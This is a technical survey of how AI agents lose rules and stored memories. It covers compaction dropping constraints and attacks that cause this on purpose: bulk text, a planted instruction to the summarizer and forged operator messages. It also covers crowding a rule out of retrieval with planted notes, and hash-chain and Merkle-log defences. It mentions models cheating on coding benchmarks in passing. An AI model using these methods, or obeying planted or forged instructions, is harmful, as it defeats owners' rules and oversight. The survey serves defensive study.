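However, their automatic check counted too many rules as preserved. Human reviewers judged that 28% of the rules it had passed were weaker than the originals, often because a qualifier was missing. In Record 4, the qualifier is that the colleague must use the phone number in the contract. If the summary keeps only "confirm Halden invoices by phone", the colleague might call the number printed on the forged invoice.

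Stronger models don't clearly solve the problem. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.7 preserved 45% of the rules after one round, slightly fewer than the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano at 52%. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex rebuild existing programs from scratch. Three rules prohibited cheating, such as downloading the original code. About one of the three was missing from the summary after the first compaction and about two by the tenth, even though the models were prompted to keep constraints. Opus 4.6 omitted the fewest rules, an average of 0.51 per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

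Salle and colleagues could not show that the missing rules led to cheating, because the cheating they saw began before the first compaction. They found that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same on their tasks whether compaction came early or late. A developer who looks only at task scores could therefore fail to notice that the rules were lost.

They also examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user instructions. The next summary kept 81% of the instructions. It lost 6% of those about features to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it is building from the files it has already written, but an instruction to leave something alone may exist only in the conversation. No one appears to have published a comparable test on the leading models of late 2026.

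### Causing the loss on purpose

Chen calls the deliberate version the Compaction-Eviction Attack. As in a prompt injection, the attacker only needs to supply something the agent will read. One variant uses a large amount of harmless-looking text to trigger compaction and crowd the rule out of the summary. The other hides an instruction telling the summarizer to leave the rule out. Someone targeting the purchasing assistant could send a long attachment first and the forged Halden invoice later in the same session.

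The table gives the percentage of sessions in which each model broke the rule, with 27 sessions behind each figure for a single model.

| Model | No rule given | Plain compaction | Bulk text | Instruction to summarizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 59 | 48 | 59 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 7 | 22 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 30 | 26 | 33 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 59 | 44 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
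| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 41 | 37 | 37 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 4 | 19 | 0 |
| All seven | 47 | 30 | 26 | 28 |

Overall, both attacks were slightly less successful than plain compaction. They did help against the two models that otherwise preserved the rule. The instruction raised GLM's violations from 0 to 6 in 27 sessions, and the bulk text raised Gemini's from 1 to 5. Against Claude, both attacks reduced violations to zero.

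This comparison may understate the effect of the bulk-text attack. ConstraintRot compacts every session, attacked or not, so it doesn't measure the attack's ability to cause a compaction that would not otherwise have happened.

Chen then tried six ways of influencing the summarizer on three models, using only the soft rules, and reported the highest violation rate for each model. These rates were 100% for DeepSeek, 85% for GLM and 65% for Claude. Chen emphasizes that Claude's rate rose to 65% from 0% with the original instruction. But the same bulk document with no instruction in it produced violation rates of 85% for DeepSeek and 40% for both GLM and Claude, so the best instructions added 15 percentage points for DeepSeek, 45 for GLM and 25 for Claude.

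For Claude, the original instruction lowered violations from 40% to zero. Perhaps telling the summarizer to omit the rule drew its attention to the rule. Choosing the best of six attempts also makes the attack look stronger than a single attempt would be, and the claim that it "defeats every model" rests on three models. Even so, the increase for GLM is large. Instructions tuned to DeepSeek or GLM succeeded against Claude only 10% to 20% of the time, so an attacker would benefit from knowing which model writes the summaries. One approach, however, raised violations above the bulk-document baseline on all three models.

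### Pinning the rule

Chen proposes a defence called pinning, which does not rely on the summarizer to preserve important rules. The software stores each rule separately, puts it back word for word after every compaction and checks that it is still there. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. With pinning, none of the seven models broke a rule in the main experiment, either after plain compaction or under attack.

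Pinning did not make the agents overcautious. In 84 sessions where the request was allowed, agents with the rule pinned completed it 99% of the time, compared with 90% when the rule was only present in the conversation. A prompt that marked outside material as untrusted did not reduce violations, because it could not restore a rule that the summary had already lost.

Software has to recognize a rule before it can pin it. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any lasting instruction to a separate list. The list captured more than 90% of the rules in each of three types of conversation, but 88% of the rules about actions. Because the model reads only what the user writes, it would catch record 4 when the owner first dictated it but not when the assistant later loaded it from the memory store. The software would need to pin rules in the store directly.

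A model can also miss a safety rule because of how it is worded. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini recognized every safety rule phrased as a command but only 62% of those phrased as statements of fact, such as a note that a patient is allergic to penicillin. Asking the model whether removing the line could make some action unsafe raised the 62% to 90%. The owner of the engineering firm would therefore do better to write "Do not pay Halden Tools until…" than "Halden invoices are confirmed by phone".

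Another option is to avoid summaries. In *Beyond Compaction*, Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) describe a system that frees space by deleting old work in a fixed order and never deletes anything the user wrote. They point out that nobody can detect a summary's errors from the summary alone. Their system would protect record 4 in the session where the owner dictated it. But the system can remove old tool results, so it might still delete the rule in a later session if the assistant had read the rule from a file partway through.

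Chen showed that a forged message can weaken the protection pinning gives. The message claimed to come from the operator, the person or company in charge of the agent, and said that a new policy replaced the pinned one. It appeared in the recent part of the conversation, which the software had not yet summarized. In a test with 60 sessions per condition, the forged message raised violations from 0% to 17%. Labelling the pinned rule as one that nothing in the conversation could override lowered the rate only to 10%.

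The pinned rule and the forged message reach the model as text in the same context window, and the model cannot reliably tell which has real authority. Chen concludes that operators need a separate channel for changing rules, one that conversation text cannot imitate. For the engineering firm, this could be a settings page that only the owner can edit. The assistant might still follow a forged message, so the firm would also want its payment software to block new bank accounts.

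## Stored but not retrieved: crowding a memory out of search results

Because a search returns only a few of the stored records, an attacker who can add entries to the memory store can hide a record without changing or deleting it. The added entries only have to match the agent's next search better than the record does. They can all be true, so an inspector who reads them may find nothing wrong.

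### How the search ranks records

Many agents search by meaning instead of exact words. An embedding model converts each record into a vector, a list of numbers that often runs to a thousand or more, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The software converts each new request in the same way and compares it with the stored vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which for a request *q* and a record *d* is

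cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching numbers, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the score is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Vectors that point in the same direction score 1. The agent sees only the *k* records with the highest scores.

Suppose the purchasing assistant retrieves five records and searches with the text of the forged Halden invoice. Before the invoice arrived, the fraudster sent five ordinary emails about Halden's invoices, and the assistant saved a note on each. One note, for example, says that Halden prints the invoice number, the amount and the bank details at the foot of the page. With invented but plausible scores, the ranking changes like this:

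| Entry | Similarity to the invoice | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five added notes on Halden invoices | 0.81 to 0.86 | – | 1 to 5 |
| Record 4: phone check for Halden | 0.78 | 1 | 6 |
| Record 5: what Halden supplies | 0.74 | 2 | 7 |
| Record 3: pay within 30 days | 0.61 | 3 | 8 |
| Record 1: quarterly budget | 0.45 | 4 | 9 |
| Record 6: Friday list | 0.40 | 5 | 10 |
| Record 2: deliveries | 0.22 | 6 | 11 |

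Record 4 was the best match and is now sixth, so the assistant doesn't see it. Records 5, 3, 1 and 6 also drop out of the results. The assistant probably pays this invoice, because paying invoices is its job. Every integrity check on the store passes, because all six original records are still there and unchanged.

The fraudster has an advantage because they write both the emails and the invoice that supplies the search text, so they can make the two match closely. Record 4 is likely to match less closely because it mentions a colleague, a phone call and a contract, none of which appears in an invoice.

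Crowding can also lead to deletion, because cleanup rules such as the one in *memorywire* can remove memories that no search has returned for a set number of days. Software that estimates each memory's usefulness from past successes and failures has a different problem. If every search returns exactly *k* memories, the log can't determine any memory's value, however long it grows, as Behnam (2026) proves in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*. In the simplest version of the model, adding the same amount *s* to every memory's value and subtracting *ks* from the agent's baseline performance leaves every prediction unchanged.

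### Retrieving more records

If the firm raises *k* to 6, record 4 returns to the results, and a sixth added note pushes it out again. An attacker who wants to push out the record at rank *r* needs *k* − *r* + 1 entries that match the query better. Each extra place in the results therefore requires only one more short note from the attacker, but on every search it takes up context window space and gives the model more loosely related text to read.

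Retrieving more records can also expose the agent to more planted text. In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026), agents searching stores of 1,000 memories used the planted ones in 34% to 39% of cases when they retrieved one memory and in 67% to 73% when they retrieved five, with little increase after that. But in *MemPoison* (2026), a study of backdoor attacks on agent memory, the attack succeeds less often once the agent retrieves more records than were planted, because the extra places go to clean records. Both studies measure how well the planted text worked, not whether the agent lost a genuine record it needed.

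### Hubs

An attacker who doesn't know what the agent will search for can try to build a hub, an entry that ranks high for very many unrelated searches. Some hubs arise naturally, because in a set of high-dimensional vectors a few tend to lie close to a great many others. Such sets also contain anti-hubs, entries that searches rarely return. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala et al., 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which one crafted image ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 text searches.

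The detector scans a finished index. It runs up to 10,000 sample searches, counts how often each item appears among the top 20 results, and flags items that appear far more often than the median. It also checks whether an item turns up for many unrelated topics and whether it keeps its rank when the searches change slightly. In two image collections of about 5,000 items, each with ten planted hubs, the ten most suspicious items included nine of the hubs. The 20 most suspicious items included all ten, so half of those flags were false alarms.

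Hubs aimed at a single topic were harder to find. When Habler and colleagues planted ten of them alongside 15 harmless general hubs, the detector's ten-item review list contained only harmless ones. The detector found all ten planted hubs once its sample searches were limited to the right topic. It also became less accurate as the share of planted items in the collection grew. In the purchasing assistant's store, five of the eleven entries come from the attacker, a larger share than any the researchers tested.

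Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, try to stop hubs before they enter the index. They keep *M* = 5,571 sentinel queries, which are sample searches chosen in advance. For each sentinel *qⱼ* they record τⱼ, the similarity of its tenth-best match. A new document *d* gets the score

*h*(*d*) = (1/*M*) × (the number of sentinels for which cos(*d*, *qⱼ*) > τⱼ)

The filter scores each new document by the share of sample searches in which it would push something out of the top ten. It holds back any document whose score exceeds a threshold, set so that about 1% of ordinary documents would exceed it. On 100,000 documents, the filter caught every hub built directly as a vector at the main test setting, and an average of 91% of those built as actual text. It added about 3% to the time needed to store a document.

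The filter also flagged 86% of the natural hubs. That could be a serious drawback for an agent's memory, because a general rule may be a natural hub. Record 3, which says to pay undisputed invoices within 30 days, is relevant to nearly every invoice the assistant receives. A filter like this might keep such a rule out of the store and so cause an omission.

### The limit on filtering at entry

The fraudster can hide record 4 without a hub, because five notes that each match only Halden invoices are enough to crowd it out of the one search that matters. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) tests this kind of attack against the paper's own filter by placing several documents close to one target search, each too specialized for the filter to reject. One document took one place in the top ten, five took five, and ten took 9.96 on average. The planted documents had a similarity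 of about 0.98 to the target search, when about 0.68 was enough to reach the top ten.

They then added checks for groups of suspiciously similar documents. An attacker who made the documents slightly less similar still took 4.5 of the ten places undetected. Tightening the checks helped only once they also rejected every legitimate batch of documents on a single topic.

Pathak and Sharma argue that a better filter can't solve this. Their proof covers filters that use only the incoming documents and the sentinel queries. The share of attacks such a filter catches, minus the share of legitimate batches it wrongly flags, can't exceed the total variation distance between attack batches and legitimate ones. That distance is 0 if the two are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. If it is 0.03, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of legitimate batches can catch at most 4% of attacks.

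How much this matters depends on how similar the two kinds of batch are. Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier on thousands of examples, and at a false-alarm rate of 1% it caught 4.2% of attacks. But for that test they had moved some of the legitimate batches to the same kind of position in the vector space as the attacks. When they left the legitimate batches in their natural positions, the classifier separated them from the attacks perfectly. The result is therefore strongest for stores whose honest users often add clusters of text on obscure subjects, and the proof doesn't show how common that is. It seems likely enough at the engineering firm, where a large order from Halden could produce five genuine emails in a week.

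A detector that also used data on what users searched for did much better. It flagged results filled with recent documents that hardly any other search returned, and it caught all of the attacks on 300 target searches at the same 1% false-alarm rate. Pathak and Sharma acknowledge that an attacker could wait until the documents were no longer recent, or run extra searches to make them look popular.

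All of these experiments on hubs and filters tested document or image search, not agent memory. When Pathak and Sharma connected their search to a language model, the model repeated the planted claim for 88% of the targets, which measures how often the planted text succeeded. Filling the top ten results with planted documents pushes out everything that was there before, but they did not test whether losing those earlier documents would have changed the answer if the planted ones had been true and harmless.

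### Has anyone measured what goes missing?

Studies of attacks on agent memory mostly track what happens to the planted text. *InjecMEM* (2026) measures how often a planted memory reaches the model and how often the model then gives the attacker's answer. In *ER-MIA*, the planted memories are meant to appear alongside genuine ones, so the attack doesn't depend on pushing the genuine ones out. Lin and colleagues call retrieval "the chokepoint" of agent memory, but the attacks they describe at that stage work by getting hostile entries retrieved.

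*memorywire* comes closest to testing crowding directly. In its experiment, software searched several memory stores and merged the results. The attacker controlled one store and put hostile entries at the top of its list. When the software ranked results by the highest score that any store reported, the share of needed records that appeared in the top five fell from 100% to 50%, and 80% of the returned entries were the attacker's.

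The share stayed at 100% with reciprocal rank fusion, which ignores the scores and adds up 1/(60 + rank) for each store that returns an entry. A record that ranks fifth in two honest stores gets 1/65 + 1/65 ≈ 0.031, more than the 1/61 ≈ 0.016 that the rogue store can give its top entry. The protection depends on the attacker controlling only one store. But memorywire copies each new memory to every store by default, so notes that the assistant itself saved from the fraudster's emails would appear in all of them.

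Crowding may be rare without an attacker. *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) examines an agent with limited storage and distinguishes discarded records from stored records that fell outside the top *k*. When the search took account of the question, all 319 failures involved discarded records. A selection method that ignored the question added 93 failures in which the record was stored but fell outside the top *k*. Retrieval may still get worse as a store grows. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark with the same name as the backdoor study, tested two memory systems with up to 500 records. As the stores grew, attacks became less effective and ordinary answers became less accurate, which is consistent with both hostile and useful memories becoming harder to retrieve.

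Researchers have studied blocked answers for longer in document search than in agent memory. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) describes a "blocker" document that makes a system refuse to answer a particular question. The attacker wants this refusal, and the user can see it, whereas an assistant that has lost record 4 doesn't refuse anything. No one seems to have published a test of the second case, which would involve adding true, harmless notes to an agent's memory and counting how often the agent then breaks a stored rule.

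### Defences against a missing result

The most dependable defence is to load critical records every time, without a search. Letta, a memory framework formerly called MemGPT, keeps core memory in the context window and archival memory in a store that the agent has to search. Record 4 belongs in core memory. A firm with hundreds of suppliers might not want every supplier's rules there, but it could file each rule under the supplier's name and load it by exact lookup whenever that name appears on an invoice. Neither method ranks records, so the attacker's notes can't crowd out the critical ones. Someone still has to decide which records are critical, and the agent must not be able to move or edit them because of an email.

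Quotas by source are useful when nobody has marked a record as critical. The firm could reserve three of the five places for records that the owner dictated and leave two for notes from email. Record 4 is the best match among the owner's records, so the search returns it however many emails the fraudster sends. The quota works only if the software reliably records where each memory came from. A note from an email would compete for the reserved places if it were labeled as the owner's.

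Quotas can also push out a more relevant memory. Behnam tested a related change, which varied the number of memories retrieved and gave some places to relevant memories that had been retrieved least often. Accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points on HotpotQA, a question-answering test, and rose by 2.7 on LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) takes the stricter approach of removing entries that its rules don't allow for a request before ranking the rest. Attacks succeeded in 6.2% to 7.1% of cases, however many memories the agent retrieved. This would help the agent retrieve record 4 only if the rules excluded the fraudster's notes, which contain nothing false.

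A firm can also run test queries with known answers. For example, it could search for "Halden Tools invoice with new bank details" and check that record 4 is among the five results. Recording the rank gives an earlier warning, because three added notes would move record 4 from first place to fourth, where the assistant would still retrieve it. A nightly test would miss notes that arrived an hour before the invoice, so the software should repeat the test after each new entry or just before a payment. These tests needn't be slow, since Pathak and Sharma's entry filter compared a new document with all 5,571 sentinels in 0.18 milliseconds. The software could also use this comparison to hold back any new entry that would push a protected record out of its test results, even if the entry affected no other search.

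Test queries can miss an attack because the attacker chooses the wording of the real invoice. Notes that closely match that wording might outrank record 4 in the real search but not in the test. Several differently worded tests would reduce this risk. The assistant could also run a second search before each payment, using a fixed phrase such as "rules about paying Halden Tools", so that what it retrieves doesn't depend entirely on the invoice.

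### Proving that a search was honest

If a firm rents its vector database, the provider could also leave record 4 out of the results, or stop the search early to save computing time. Verifiable search can expose this. Before any search, the firm or the provider publishes a commitment, which is a short fingerprint of the index's exact contents. The provider then sends its results with a proof that it ran the agreed search on that index.

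For large databases, the proof usually doesn't establish that the results are the true top *k*. These databases link similar vectors in a graph, and the search follows the links towards the request, comparing it with only a small part of the collection. It occasionally misses a close match. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases*, consider that exact search needs too much computation for long vectors, so their system, VIDA, proves that the provider followed the approximate search correctly.

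The simplest proof sends the client every vector that the search examined, and the client repeats the search. For a collection of about a million texts, one such proof was 77.6 megabytes. VIDA replaces the vectors with compact proofs of their distances from the request. *Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) uses a zero-knowledge proof, which also keeps the rest of the index secret from the client.

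| System | Vectors | Numbers in each vector | Time per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIDA, returning 400 results | 999,000 | 3,072 | 0.52 s, including transfer and checking |
| Atlas | 1 million | 128 | 0.80 s to create the proof |
| Atlas | 100 million | 128 | 1.98 s to create the proof |
| Atlas | 1 million | 960 | 36.66 s to create the proof |

An older method took 6.1 seconds on the VIDA task. Atlas slows down mainly with longer vectors and more thorough searches, not with larger collections. In a complete question-answering system, it needed 13.3 seconds per question. Shortening the vectors to 128 numbers cut this to 4.3 seconds but lowered answer scores by 3.5 to 6.1 points. An assistant that makes a few payments a day could tolerate either delay. *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) saves time by creating proofs only when a client challenges a result. According to Avramov and colleagues,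 however, its search finds the true nearest match at most half the time.

None of these proofs would reveal that the fraudster had crowded out record 4. The five notes entered the store in the normal way, so they are in the index that the commitment covers. A correct search of that index returns them and ranks record 4 sixth, and the provider can prove that it searched correctly. Avramov and colleagues treat whether the index is well formed as a separate problem. Zhou and colleagues assume that the data owner is honest, but an honest owner who didn't know about the fraud would also sign an index containing the five notes.

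A firm with a modest number of records can check the ranking without cryptography. Ten thousand vectors of 1,024 numbers take about 41 megabytes at four bytes per number, so the assistant's own computer can store them and compare every one with the request. The firm then gets the exact top five without having to trust a search provider, but the fraudster's notes can still crowd other records out of those five places.

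## How hash chains and Merkle logs expose a removed record

Hash chains and Merkle logs give an inspector compact evidence of what the memory store used to hold. The agent's software keeps a log next to the memory store and adds an entry whenever it saves a record. Suppose the purchasing assistant's log has six entries, one for each record, in numerical order. If the owner later deletes a record, the software adds a seventh entry, called a tombstone, and leaves the first six unchanged.

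### The chain rule

A cryptographic hash function, written H, turns a text of any length into a fixed-length fingerprint, which is 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. The fingerprint is easy to compute, but finding two different texts with the same fingerprint should be infeasible. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) chained these fingerprints together to prove when documents existed. They wanted a digital equivalent of the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages are hard to tamper with without being noticed.

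In the simplest kind of chain, each fingerprint depends on one record and on the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the i-th record and h₀ is an agreed starting value, such as a string of zeros. Because each fingerprint is used to compute the next, h₆ depends on every word of all six records. To check the log, a verifier starts from h₀, recomputes each fingerprint and compares it with the stored one.

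Now suppose someone cuts record 4 and its fingerprint, d6e8, out of the log and changes nothing else. (These fingerprints are invented and much shorter than real ones.)

| Record | Stored fingerprint | Fingerprint the verifier computes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | a90b | a90b |
| 3 | 3f52 | 3f52 |
| 5 | 18c4 | 95ba |
| 6 | e27d | 40f7 |

The check fails at record 5. The software originally combined record 5 with record 4's fingerprint, d6e8, but with record 4 missing, the verifier has only record 3's fingerprint to use. An edit to record 5 would cause the same failure, so the failure shows where the log changed but not whether a record was edited or removed.

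### Two attacks that the chain misses

If the attacker removes record 6 instead, the check passes. The remaining five records still form a valid chain, because none of their fingerprints depends on a later record. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*. They consider it realistic because an intruder wants to delete the newest entries, which cover the time just before the break-in. If an agent's newest record is a rule its owner dictated this morning, an attacker can delete it and the check will still pass.

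An attacker who can rewrite the log can also remove record 4 and repair the chain. H uses no secret, so the attacker can compute 95ba and 40f7 and replace the old fingerprints with them. Haber and Stornetta foresaw this and concluded that the only way to cheat their time-stamping service was to prepare a false chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. Their defence was to spread the chain among the service's customers. Each customer kept a signed certificate containing details of the previous request and learned who had made the next one, so a challenger could follow the chain from customer to customer.

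In a simpler version of this idea, the firm can record the number of entries and the latest fingerprint, here (6, e27d), and keep this checkpoint somewhere the attacker can't reach, such as the owner's phone.

| Attack | Check of the chain | Comparison with the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Cut record 4 only | Fails at record 5 | Fails: five entries |
| Cut record 6 | Passes | Fails: five entries |
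| Cut record 4 and recompute | Passes | Fails: five entries, wrong fingerprint |
| Cut record 4, recompute and add a filler record | Passes | Fails: wrong fingerprint |

The count is also useful once the log has grown. If the log now has nine entries, the verifier recomputes the chain through the sixth and compares the result with e27d. This check doesn't cover entries 7 to 9 until the firm saves a new checkpoint.

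### Signatures and disposable keys

The firm could also store signed checkpoints in the log itself. A signer creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. An attacker without the private key can't sign a fingerprint for a shortened chain. But old signatures stay valid, so if the log contains a signed checkpoint for the first three records, the attacker can cut records 4 to 6 and present that checkpoint as the latest one. An attacker who has taken over the computer that holds the private key can sign a new chain.

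Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, dealt with stolen keys by making each key disposable. The logging computer shares a starting key with a trusted computer elsewhere. It gives every entry an authentication code, which is a fingerprint that nobody can compute without the current key. It then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old one:

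Aᵢ₊₁ = H(Aᵢ)

An intruder who arrives after record 6 finds only the key A₇ and can't reverse the hash to recover earlier keys. If they removed record 4 and closed the gap, records 5 and 6 would move to positions 4 and 5, and the intruder would need A₄ and A₅ to compute their new codes. The trusted computer still has the starting key, so it can derive every later key and check every code.

The intruder can still truncate the log by deleting records 4 to 6, which leaves three entries with genuine codes. Schneier and Kelsey wrote that the trusted computer would notice the deletion the next time the two machines communicated. Ma and Tsudik object that it can't, unless it knows how many entries to expect. Schneier and Kelsey's method protects a finished log, because the log ends with a closing entry that an intruder can't forge earlier in the sequence, but an assistant's memory log may stay open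 for years. The intruder also can't write a valid fourth entry without A₄, so the trusted computer should detect the deletion when it checks the code of the next record the assistant saves.

Ma and Tsudik found another gap in the same method. Schneier and Kelsey let a less trusted inspector check the chain and then ask the trusted computer to verify only the last code. An intruder who breaks in just before the software writes record 6 obtains A₆ and can replace record 4 with a harmless note, recompute the chain and give record 6 a valid code. The inspector's check passes, and the trusted computer detects the change only if it also tests the codes for records 4 and 5.

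Their own solution combines each new signature with all the earlier ones into a single running signature and erases the individual ones. To shorten the log to three entries, an intruder would need the running signature as it stood after record 3, which the software has overwritten. However, verifying one entry requires verifying them all. A full backup made after record 3 could also undermine the protection, because it would contain the old running signature and probably the key in use at the time. An insider who restored it would have a valid three-entry log and could keep adding to it. A checkpoint on the owner's phone would expose this.

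None of these methods protects what the software writes after the intruder takes control. As Schneier and Kelsey put it, the machine will then log whatever the attacker wants.

### Merkle trees

A chain is enough for six records, but it is cumbersome for a very large log because a verifier can't skip entries. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) considers a log of 80 million events. Proving that a randomly chosen event is in a hash chain of that length would take about 40 million hashes on average, or 800 megabytes. The paper's tree-based log needs about 3 kilobytes for the same proof.

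A Merkle tree hashes each record separately, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs until only one remains, the root. For the six records it looks like this, where H12 covers records 1 and 2, H1234 covers records 1 to 4, and so on:

```
                  R6
              /        \
         H1234          H56
        /     \        /   \
     H12      H34    H5     H6
    /   \    /   \    |      |
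   H1   H2  H3   H4  r5     r6
   |    |   |    |
   r1   r2  r3   r4
```

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) specifies how to split the records between branches and how to hash them. The number of records in the left branch is the largest power of two smaller than the total, so six records split into four and two. Before hashing, the software puts a 0 byte in front of a record and a 1 byte in front of a pair of fingerprints. Without this difference, someone could present a pair of fingerprints as a record.

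An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the tree. For record 4 it consists of H3, H12 and H56, and a verifier who holds the root R6 uses it as follows:

1. Hash the text of record 4 to get H4.
2. Combine H3 and H4 to get H34.
3. Combine H12 and H34 to get H1234.
4. Combine H1234 and H56, and compare the result with R6.

The verifier needs the text of record 4 but none of the other records. A proof for a log of *n* entries has at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ hashes, so doubling the log adds one hash to the longest proof. The maximum is 3 hashes for six entries, 14 for 10,000 and 27 for 80 million. Twenty-seven SHA-256 hashes take up 864 bytes. Crosby and Wallach's proofs are larger, partly because they also include a path to the newest event.

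Inclusion proofs have an obvious limitation in an omission attack, because somebody has to ask about the right record. An assistant that has lost record 4 has no reason to request proof that it is there. A consistency proof avoids this problem by showing that an older version of the log is the beginning of the newer one, whatever the entries say. Suppose the firm saved R6 and the log now has eight entries:

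```
                R8
            /        \
       H1234          H5678
       /   \          /   \
    H12    H34     H56    H78
```

The proof consists of H1234, H56 and H78. The verifier combines H1234 with H56, which should give the old root, R6. It then combines H56 with H78, and H1234 with the result, which should give the new root, R8. If both match, the first six entries are unchanged. If someone had removed record 4, record 5 would have moved into fourth place and changed H1234, and nobody could find hashes that produced both roots. The proof needs at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 hashes, or 28 for 80 million entries. The verifier doesn't have to read record 4 or know about it.

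### Asking for every critical rule

Crosby and Wallach also describe a way to prove that a search has returned everything it should. The software marks certain records as important when it saves them. Any branch containing such a record gets the mark too, and the hashes include the marks. If only record 4 is marked, then H34, H1234 and the root have the mark, but H12 and H56 don't.

When the assistant asks for all marked records, the server returns record 4 together with the unmarked fingerprints H3, H12 and H56. The assistant's software recomputes the root from these. To leave out record 4, the server would have to present H34 as unmarked, and the root would no longer match. A dishonest server could still have built the tree with the wrong mark from the start, so the software has to check each important record soon after saving it.

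Such a request doesn't rank records or limit the results to *k*, so a crowding attack can't displace record 4. The mark could also be a keyword, such as a supplier's name. But the firm has to choose the kinds of mark when it creates the log, and the software that saves the records has to apply them correctly.

### Certificate Transparency

The best-known Merkle logs belong to Certificate Transparency, a system for monitoring the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. If a certification authority issues a certificate to an impostor, the website's real owner might never hear of it. Certificate Transparency therefore puts certificates in public logs, where anyone can search for ones that should not exist. This works only if log operators can't omit one undetected.

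When an operator accepts a certificate, it returns a signed receipt, which Laurie and colleagues describe as a promise to add the certificate to the tree within a fixed time, called the maximum merge delay. The operator also regularly signs the tree's current size and root, which together form a tree head. Anyone with a receipt can later ask for an inclusion proof, and if the operator can't provide one, the receipt is evidence that the operator broke its promise. Other parties run monitors, which download all the entries, recompute the root and compare it with the signed one. The specification by Laurie and colleagues formally replaces RFC 6962, but it is experimental, and newer logs still accept certificates in the RFC 6962 format.

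Receipts would also make it harder for a compromised application to report that it had saved record 4 when it had saved nothing. This would work only if another company ran the log and the assistant required that company's signed receipt.

### Different histories for different readers

Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest operator can get around these checks by showing different people inconsistent versions of a log. They conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party, and leave the remedy outside their specification.

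Suppose a provider hosts the purchasing assistant's log and shows the firm's auditor a tree with all six records, but shows the assistant a tree that omits record 4. Each tree has a correctly signed root and valid inclusion proofs. The auditor finds nothing wrong, and the assistant pays the forged invoice.

The two readers can expose the fraud only by comparing what they received. No consistency proof can connect the five-entry root to the six-entry one, because the trees differ from the fourth entry on. If the provider adds a filler record to make the sizes equal, the auditor and the assistant hold signed tree heads with the same size but different roots, and the provider can't plausibly deny having signed both. Crosby and Wallach recommend that clients immediately pass each new root to several auditors, at least one of whom must be honest. Alternatively, the operator can publish its roots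 where everyone sees the same version, such as in a newspaper.

Witnesses make this comparison routine. A witness is an outside party that stores the last root it saw, asks for a consistency proof when a new one appears, and signs the new root only if the proof is valid. The assistant could refuse any root without enough witness signatures. Schneier and Kelsey proposed an early version in which separate computers regularly record one another's latest fingerprints in their own logs. An attacker who controls one computer then can't rewrite its earlier entries without contradicting the fingerprints the others recorded.

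The attacker might control some of the witnesses too. Haber and Stornetta proposed letting the hash of the document choose which *k* people must sign it. If a fraction ε of the candidates is dishonest, an attacker has to try about ε⁻ᵏ documents before the hash selects only accomplices. With 10% dishonest and six signers, that is a million attempts. If 90% are dishonest, the same protection requires about 132 signers. An attacker who automates the creation of filler records could make a million attempts quickly, so a firm would want more than six signers.

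### How real logs have failed

In a talk, *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitor called Cert Spotter, counted 23 failures of Certificate Transparency logs between 2016 and 2025. Sixteen ended the log's operation. In six, the operator issued a receipt for a certificate but never added it to the log, an unintentional omission. Four involved inconsistent tree heads. Two of those logs failed because an operator connected a test log to the real log's storage, another because an operator reused a key for a test log, and the fourth after a botched database recovery. A security compromise caused only one of the 23 failures.

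One of the omissions happened in March 2025 at DigiCert, a certificate authority that also runs logs. *DigiCert working to address log issues* (Blevins, 2025) is the company's own account. Google told DigiCert on 17 March that its logs were missing their deadlines. The next day, the investigating team reported that it had seen no major problem. By the end of the month, DigiCert had found certificates in its Nessie log's database that were still missing from the tree after several days. The database was overloaded, with around 880 million entries. Staff had been receiving automatic alerts since 20 March, but nobody acted on them until 31 March. DigiCert blamed alert fatigue, gaps in training and unclear ownership, and recommended retiring the log.

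Google could detect the problem from outside because receipts set a deadline that others could check. But the cryptography did not make anyone respond, so a firm that sets up a log for its assistant has to decide who will act when a check fails.

Ayer recommends that an operator issue a receipt only after it has stored a signed tree head that covers the new entry. Let's Encrypt (2025) describes newer logs that follow this approach by holding each submission until it is in the log. This slows submission slightly but eliminates the merge delay. An agent's memory tool could likewise report "saved" only once record 4 is in the log.

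### Merkle logs for AI agents

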